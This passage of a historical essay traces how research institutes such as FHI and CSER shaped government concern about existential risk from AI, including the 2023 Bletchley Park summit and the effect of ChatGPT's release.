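These scandals did surprisingly little harm to the subject as a whole. Officials discussed existential risk from AI at the White House and 10 Downing Street in 2023, the year after FTX collapsed and the same year as the row over Bostrom's email. That November, the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

The institutes advised officials for years. The German government's scientific attaché approached CSER in 2013, and they held a joint meeting on existential risk in 2014. Bostrom addressed a United Nations meeting in 2015. Sandberg names eight people from FHI who were invited to speak to the British Parliament, and Boris Johnson quoted Ord's book at the United Nations in 2021. But these contacts mostly led to reports and recommendations, and few heads of government treated AI as an urgent danger.

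OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 best explains the change. The institutes' arguments changed little between 2021 and 2023, but officials could now use a system that made those arguments seem less remote. Some of the most persuasive advocates were also new. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke about extinction in September 2023, she quoted a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The statement's signatories included the heads of the leading AI companies and some of the world's most cited computer scientists.

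The institutes help explain why governments worried about losing control of AI as well as about jobs, privacy and false information. They had spent a decade developing the concern about control, and some of their former staff were in or near government when ministers wanted advice. Famous computer scientists might have raised the alarm without them, since Turing had speculated about machines taking control in the early 1950s. But even the newer advocates were not wholly independent of the institutes. Russell had spoken at an FHI conference in 2013, and Altman had praised Bostrom's book before he helped to found OpenAI.
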